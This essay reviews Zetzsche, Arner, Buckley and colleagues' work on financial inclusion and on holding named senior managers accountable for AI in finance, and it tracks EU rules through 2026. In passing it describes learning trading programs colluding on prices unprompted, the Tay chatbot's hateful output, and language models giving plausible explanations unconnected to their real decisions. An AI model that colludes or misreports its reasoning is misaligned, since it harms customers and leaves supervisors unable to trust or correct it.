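### Digital finance for people without banks

People with no bank account may still be better off depending on one technology company than having no service. Zetzsche, Buckley and Arner wrote about this group in *FinTech for Financial Inclusion*, a report for the Alliance for Financial Inclusion. They recommend that countries start with digital identity and then build payment systems that connect different providers. Countries should next introduce simple accounts, which governments can use to pay wages and benefits, and then develop the rules and infrastructure for a wider range of financial services.

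Identity comes first because a provider has to know who its customers are. If checking a customer's papers costs $10 and her account earns the provider $2 a year, recovering the cost takes five years. With a ten-cent digital check, it takes less than a month. Connected payment systems matter because an account is of little use if its owner can pay only customers of the same company.

Kenya's mobile phone service M-PESA shows how much digital payments can do, and that they can spread before a country has a national digital identity system. In 2010 its operator and Equity Bank added M-KESHO, which offered interest-bearing accounts, loans and insurance. In the TechFin article, Zetzsche and colleagues praise M-PESA for reaching neglected rural areas and for working in societies where many people cannot read or write. They also note that its prices reflect weak competition and that many people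 and businesses have come to depend on it.

The evidence for the recommended order is therefore limited. Mobile phones became cheaper and incomes rose in many countries while digital finance was spreading, so a rise in accounts does not show which reform caused it. More accounts may not mean better services, and people who refuse to share their data could get worse terms. During the pandemic, when lockdowns pushed more finance online, Zetzsche, Arner, Buckley and Atilla Yucel argued for a strategy covering the whole digital ecosystem, according to NextBillion's *Articles by Dirk A. Zetzsche*. Zetzsche's chair and the Alliance are now studying how financial inclusion affects financial stability.

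Buckley, Arner and Zetzsche (2023) brought many of these subjects together in *FinTech*, a book that Cambridge University Press published online in November 2023. It covers TechFins, data regulation and DeFi, and includes a chapter called *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance*. In March 2026 Zetzsche said that the three were finalising a book for Oxford University Press on inclusive and sustainable finance. It is about how regulation can support investment with social or environmental benefits while keeping markets efficient and stable. Zetzsche added that "one size never fits all", a view that suits the Kenyan case better than a fixed order of reforms does.

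## Artificial intelligence in finance and the case for responsible managers

Zetzsche drew on his work on data-driven lending and company boards in a paper about AI in finance, which he wrote with Arner, Buckley and Brian Tang, the founding director of a law and technology laboratory at the University of Hong Kong. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Zetzsche, Arner and colleagues, 2020) set out a first version of the argument, and Buckley and colleagues published the final version in the *Sydney Law Review* in 2021. The article reuses an example of unfair lending from the earlier work on TechFins and cites Enriques and Zetzsche's article on boards for its three categories of risk.

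Its main proposal is that a financial firm should make a named senior manager responsible for its AI. Here "human in the loop" chiefly means someone with that responsibility, whether or not she sees the individual decisions, though people often use the phrase for someone who approves each decision a machine makes. A bank that scores 50,000 loan applications a day can't have its head of lending check them all, but a regulator can still hold her responsible for the system that scores them.

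### The black box problem

In the 2020 abstract, Zetzsche and colleagues wrote that nobody understands how some AI works or why it acted as it did, "rendering accountability impossible". The broader, less fatalistic 2021 definition describes the black box problem as the risk that an AI causes harm nobody foresaw or noticed, either because people can't follow its workings or because it runs without human supervision.

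Under this definition, even a simple program can be a black box. In 2019 it emerged that Deutsche Bank had set two parameters wrongly in a 2010 system for detecting financial crime. The mistake was probably not hard to understand once someone looked.

Buckley and colleagues divide the risks into information asymmetry, data dependency and interdependency. Information asymmetry means that the supplier of an AI system usually understands it better than the bank that buys it or the bank's supervisor, and has commercial reasons to keep it that way. Data dependency means that the same program can behave differently when its data change, so a credit model that works well in one country may discriminate in another. Interdependency means that AI systems react to each other. Trading programs have caused sudden crashes in this way, and programs that learn from experience might also learn to keep prices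 high together because this is more profitable than competing, even if nobody instructs them to collude.

Financial supervisors would struggle with these problems even if they had unlimited money and expertise. A supervisor could examine a model carefully and still not know how it will behave with next year's data or alongside a competitor's model.

### Licences, legal personality and sanctions

Regulators could require AI to be licensed before financial firms use it. Buckley and colleagues object that approval is slow and expensive, while developers change their programs constantly. If approval takes three months and a supplier improves its model every week, the supplier will be about a dozen versions ahead when the licence arrives, and the bank will have to choose between an old model and an unlicensed one. A learning system would also keep changing after approval, as Enriques and Zetzsche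 had pointed out for company software. Tests are also of limited value if the test data differ from the data the system processes in use.

Another idea is to give an algorithm limited legal personality, with its own capital to pay claims and a switch that turns it off when the capital runs out. It would be difficult to work out how much capital the algorithm needs if nobody knows the limits of what it can do. Buckley and colleagues think regulators have cheaper options, such as requiring firms to report losses from AI and then restricting the systems that cause them.

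Punishing the AI makes even less sense, because losing a bonus or being publicly named does not deter a program. Regulators can fine the firm, but they usually have to prove negligence or bad intent, which is hard when they can't establish how the system worked.

Buckley and colleagues therefore want public supervisors (external governance) to work mainly through a firm's own managers, board and procedures (internal governance). Several countries already had personal responsibility regimes, which make named senior managers answerable for defined parts of a firm's business. The UK introduced one for banks in 2016 and later extended it to insurers and asset managers. Each senior manager in the UK regime has a written statement of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to control the area it covers. Managers can delegate the work but must choose a suitable person and make sure it is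 done. Australian banks also give their regulator a map of who is responsible for what, and Hong Kong securities firms must name a manager in charge of IT.

The article proposes adding explicit responsibility for AI to these regimes. The idea had support from IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, which in June 2020 consulted on asking firms to designate senior managers to oversee AI from development to use.

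### Due diligence, explanation and review

Three tools would support the responsible manager. The first, AI due diligence, is a full check of a system before the firm buys or deploys it, including a map of its data and an analysis of gaps and bias. The second, explainability, means that somebody can explain the system's functions, limits and risks for as long as the firm uses it. Buckley and colleagues argue that the level of detail should depend on the risk and on who needs the explanation, but the manager must at least be able to satisfy her regulator.

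AI review committees would include independent people from several disciplines, though the manager and the board would keep the final responsibility. The article's best example is Axon, a maker of police body cameras, which accepted its ethics board's advice not to put facial recognition in its cameras. The example became weaker in June 2022, when nine members of that board resigned after Axon announced plans for drones armed with Tasers. Buckley and colleagues say that regulators should create the committees but don't explain who would appoint the members. A committee that the firm can ignore or dissolve is also a weak check on a profitable product.

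The article's example of unfair lending is a credit model that relies on how consistently people use their telephones. Such a model might count the days on which an applicant calls or sends a message, and reject anyone below 90%. A woman whose religion keeps her off the phone every Saturday, but who uses it every other day of the week, would reach 24 days out of 28, or 86%. The model would reject her even if she had never missed a payment. Its data doesn't include religion, so searching the data for that word would find nothing.

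The head of consumer lending should catch this before the bank buys the model. She could ask the supplier why daily phone use should predict repayment, and whether the model would do as well without it. She might be unable to compare rejection rates by religion, because the bank probably doesn't record religion and European data protection law restricts collecting it. But she could ask how many rejected applicants had a gap in phone use on the same day every week. A review committee might help, since someone from outside the lending department may recognise the Saturday pattern. Counting active weeks instead of active days would remove most of the problem.

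If she misses it, she has to explain to the supervisor what the model did and why the bank used it, and she can't simply blame the supplier. Zetzsche, Arner and colleagues make the manager responsible for contractors and IT, "including AI", in *Regulating AI in Finance*, a short version of the argument for an Oxford law blog. The rejected applicant would not necessarily get anything, because the 2021 article deliberately leaves aside private claims for compensation.

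The proposal is less clear about what happens if the manager did everything right. Zetzsche and colleagues write that managers will "nonetheless be responsible" when an AI misbehaves, but also that due diligence and explainability are "the keys to their personal defence". If careful managers have a defence, as they do in the UK, nobody will be punished for a flaw that no reasonable check would have found. If they have none, they carry a risk they can't reduce. I think the first reading is the sensible one, but it means that the proposal removes ignorance as an excuse without quite eliminating the black box defence, which Zetzsche and colleagues promise to do in the article's abstract.

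### Can managers control what they do not understand?

Buckley and colleagues argue that personal liability gives senior managers a strong reason to improve reporting, set limits and demand answers from suppliers, even though managers who didn't build an AI may understand it no better than supervisors do. They also want an off switch, citing Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began producing antisemitic and misogynistic messages within 16 hours of its release.

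Much of this reply is right. A manager does not need to understand every calculation to test a system's results, restrict its use or refuse to buy it. Buckley and colleagues report that senior people at some major Australian banks accepted assurances from AI developers that they would not have accepted from other suppliers. Liability should discourage that, but it can't produce knowledge that nobody has. An off switch also helps only when someone notices the harm. Tay's messages were public, whereas the telephone model could reject people for years without anyone noticing.

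Some evidence comes from an enforcement case that did not involve AI. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers lost access to their money. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised its main IT supplier properly. The case shows that a regulator can hold a named manager to account for technology that another company built, but the fine came five years after the failure. The case also concerned checks that a manager knew how to make, so it provides little evidence about systems whose faults nobody could have found.

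The size of the fine also matters to the objection that managers won't stop a system that makes money. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many bankers did not understand the complex products they sold but earned too much from them to stop. Buckley and colleagues admit that their proposal leaves the profit motive in place, and rely on personal penalties for failure to outweigh it. For example, if a risky system adds £200,000 to a manager's pay and carries a 5% chance of a £100,000 fine, the expected fine is only £5,000. If she also faces a 5% chance of a ban that would cost her £5 million in future earnings, the expected cost rises by £250,000, and stopping the system becomes the better choice. The proposal therefore answers the objection only if regulators are willing to impose penalties that end careers.

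Harsh penalties bring the opposite danger, that good managers will avoid AI or leave the job to less careful people. Individual liability could also make managers less inclined to watch their colleagues, while collective liability could make everyone too cautious. Buckley and colleagues discuss the Australian bank Westpac, where faults in software developed in-house contributed to 23 million breaches of financial crime law over five years, mostly failures to report money transfers, and to a penalty of A$1.3 billion. They propose a compromise in which the board shares some core duties and individuals answer for the rest.

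The Westpac case shows how much damage ordinary software can do, but it doesn't show where to draw that line. Most of the breaches happened before Australia's responsibility regime took effect in July 2018, so the case can't show whether the regime would have prevented them. The fear that such regimes hold back innovation looks exaggerated, at least for larger firms. In a 2019 British survey, three years after the UK regime began, two-thirds of the financial firms that responded already used machine learning.

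A more awkward problem is that the threat of a ban could undermine the article's own suggestion that regulators might let firms report and fix AI failures without blame, so that everyone can learn from them. A manager who expects a ban has good reason to keep quiet about a failure. Regulators could protect prompt reporting and punish concealment, but the article does not work out how to combine blame-free reporting with bans.

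### When the financial firm is not in control

Zetzsche returned to the subject at a Luxembourg conference in March 2025 with Julia Sinnig, an assistant professor at the university. In their slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Sinnig and Zetzsche, 2025), they raise the possibility of AI companies outside financial regulation becoming the "puppet leader" of banks and funds. They also ask whether regulating AI through financial firms can work, noting that these firms "do not / cannot control AI/data".

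The 2021 article expected financial firms to run more AI themselves, but many now rent it from outside, which seriously challenges the article's position. The European Central Bank has warned that banks and funds are concentrating their activities with a few American suppliers, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*. A bank's head of lending can refuse to buy a model, but she can't inspect its training data or stop the supplier from changing it.

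Careful managers may also fail to prevent systemic risk. Suppose twenty funds use the same model and each holds 1% of a company's bonds. Every responsible manager has tested the model and can explain why it recommends selling after bad results. When bad results arrive, all twenty sell, and a fifth of the company's bonds comes onto the market at once. Each manager could defend her own decision, but none could have seen what the others were about to do.

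Sinnig and Zetzsche list five approaches. Regulators could set rules for AI itself, such as explainability and an "ultimate switch", or rely on financial regulation, including the human in the loop. They could also open up data, use competition law against dominant companies, or limit foreign acquisitions. Sinnig and Zetzsche suggest combining all five, but put a question mark after the suggestion. Their slides do not cover which approach should come first or what to do when two conflict. For instance, opening up data might weaken dominant suppliers but also lead more firms to train similar models on the same information. Sinnig and Zetzsche may have answered some of these questions in their talk.

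The responsible manager was the centre of the 2021 proposal but is part of only one of the five approaches in the slides. The two positions are compatible if managers answer for how their own firm uses AI and public authorities deal with suppliers and with risks that build up across the market.

### Law and technology in late 2026

EU law has moved towards this division of work. The AI Act classes systems that assess consumers' creditworthiness as high-risk, which would cover the telephone model. Lenders will have to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, although the Act does not make those people personally answerable to a financial supervisor. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but according to AI Agent Store's *Weekly signal* (2026), the Council of the EU gave final approval on 29 June to amendments that move key deadlines for high-risk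 systems. The European Commission originally proposed December 2027 as the latest date for systems of this kind.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) was only a proposal when the 2021 article appeared. It now makes a firm's management body collectively responsible for technology risk, whereas Buckley and colleagues wanted a named manager to be responsible. It also requires plans for leaving a supplier. In its non-binding resolution *Impact of artificial intelligence on the financial sector* (2025), the European Parliament asked the Commission and supervisors to assess whether such plans are feasible for AI models hosted by outside companies. A bank can copy its files to another cloud service, but a different model may give different answers about the same borrowers, and the bank would have to test it from the beginning.

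Older financial law also covers AI. Azzutti (2026), in *AI Governance after MiFID II*, examines the EU's main directive on investment services, which applies whether a person or a program gives the advice. He finds that the directive can accommodate new technology but gives little guidance on the risks specific to AI, and argues for duties that vary with the risk of each use.

Some of the 2021 article's premises about AI are out of date. Buckley and colleagues thought AI was poorly suited to compliance work because legal terms such as "fair" and "reasonable" depend on context, but language models now interpret such terms in context. They also wrote that no software yet existed to monitor a self-learning AI, whereas developers now use AI models to monitor other models. Sinnig and Zetzsche mention auditing AI in their slides but warn of a "Nirvana state", which recalls the tech nirvana fallacy.

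Better AI makes explanations easier to get, but they become harder to trust because a language model can produce a fluent reason for rejecting a borrower that had little to do with the actual decision. A manager would learn more by changing one fact at a time, such as filling in the Saturday gap in the borrower's phone record, and checking whether the decision changes.

AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps with little human direction, make the manager's role harder. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI, and that agents are beginning to take on more discretion in areas such as trading strategies. In RTL Lëtzebuerg's *"Gréissten Defi" fir Europäeschen a Lëtzebuerger Finanzsecteur* (2026), Claude Marx, head of Luxembourg's financial supervisor, warned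 that current management systems are not prepared for AI. British regulators are still considering who should be responsible when autonomous systems make decisions, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*.

Zetzsche's public comments on AI in 2026 have been brief. In his March interview with the University of Luxembourg, he said that the chair would continue to study how AI and other technologies can serve inclusive finance and financial literacy, particularly in developing countries. He was also listed as a speaker at the university's *12th Fintech Conference* on 7 October, which had sessions on AI agents and on AI in financial supervision.
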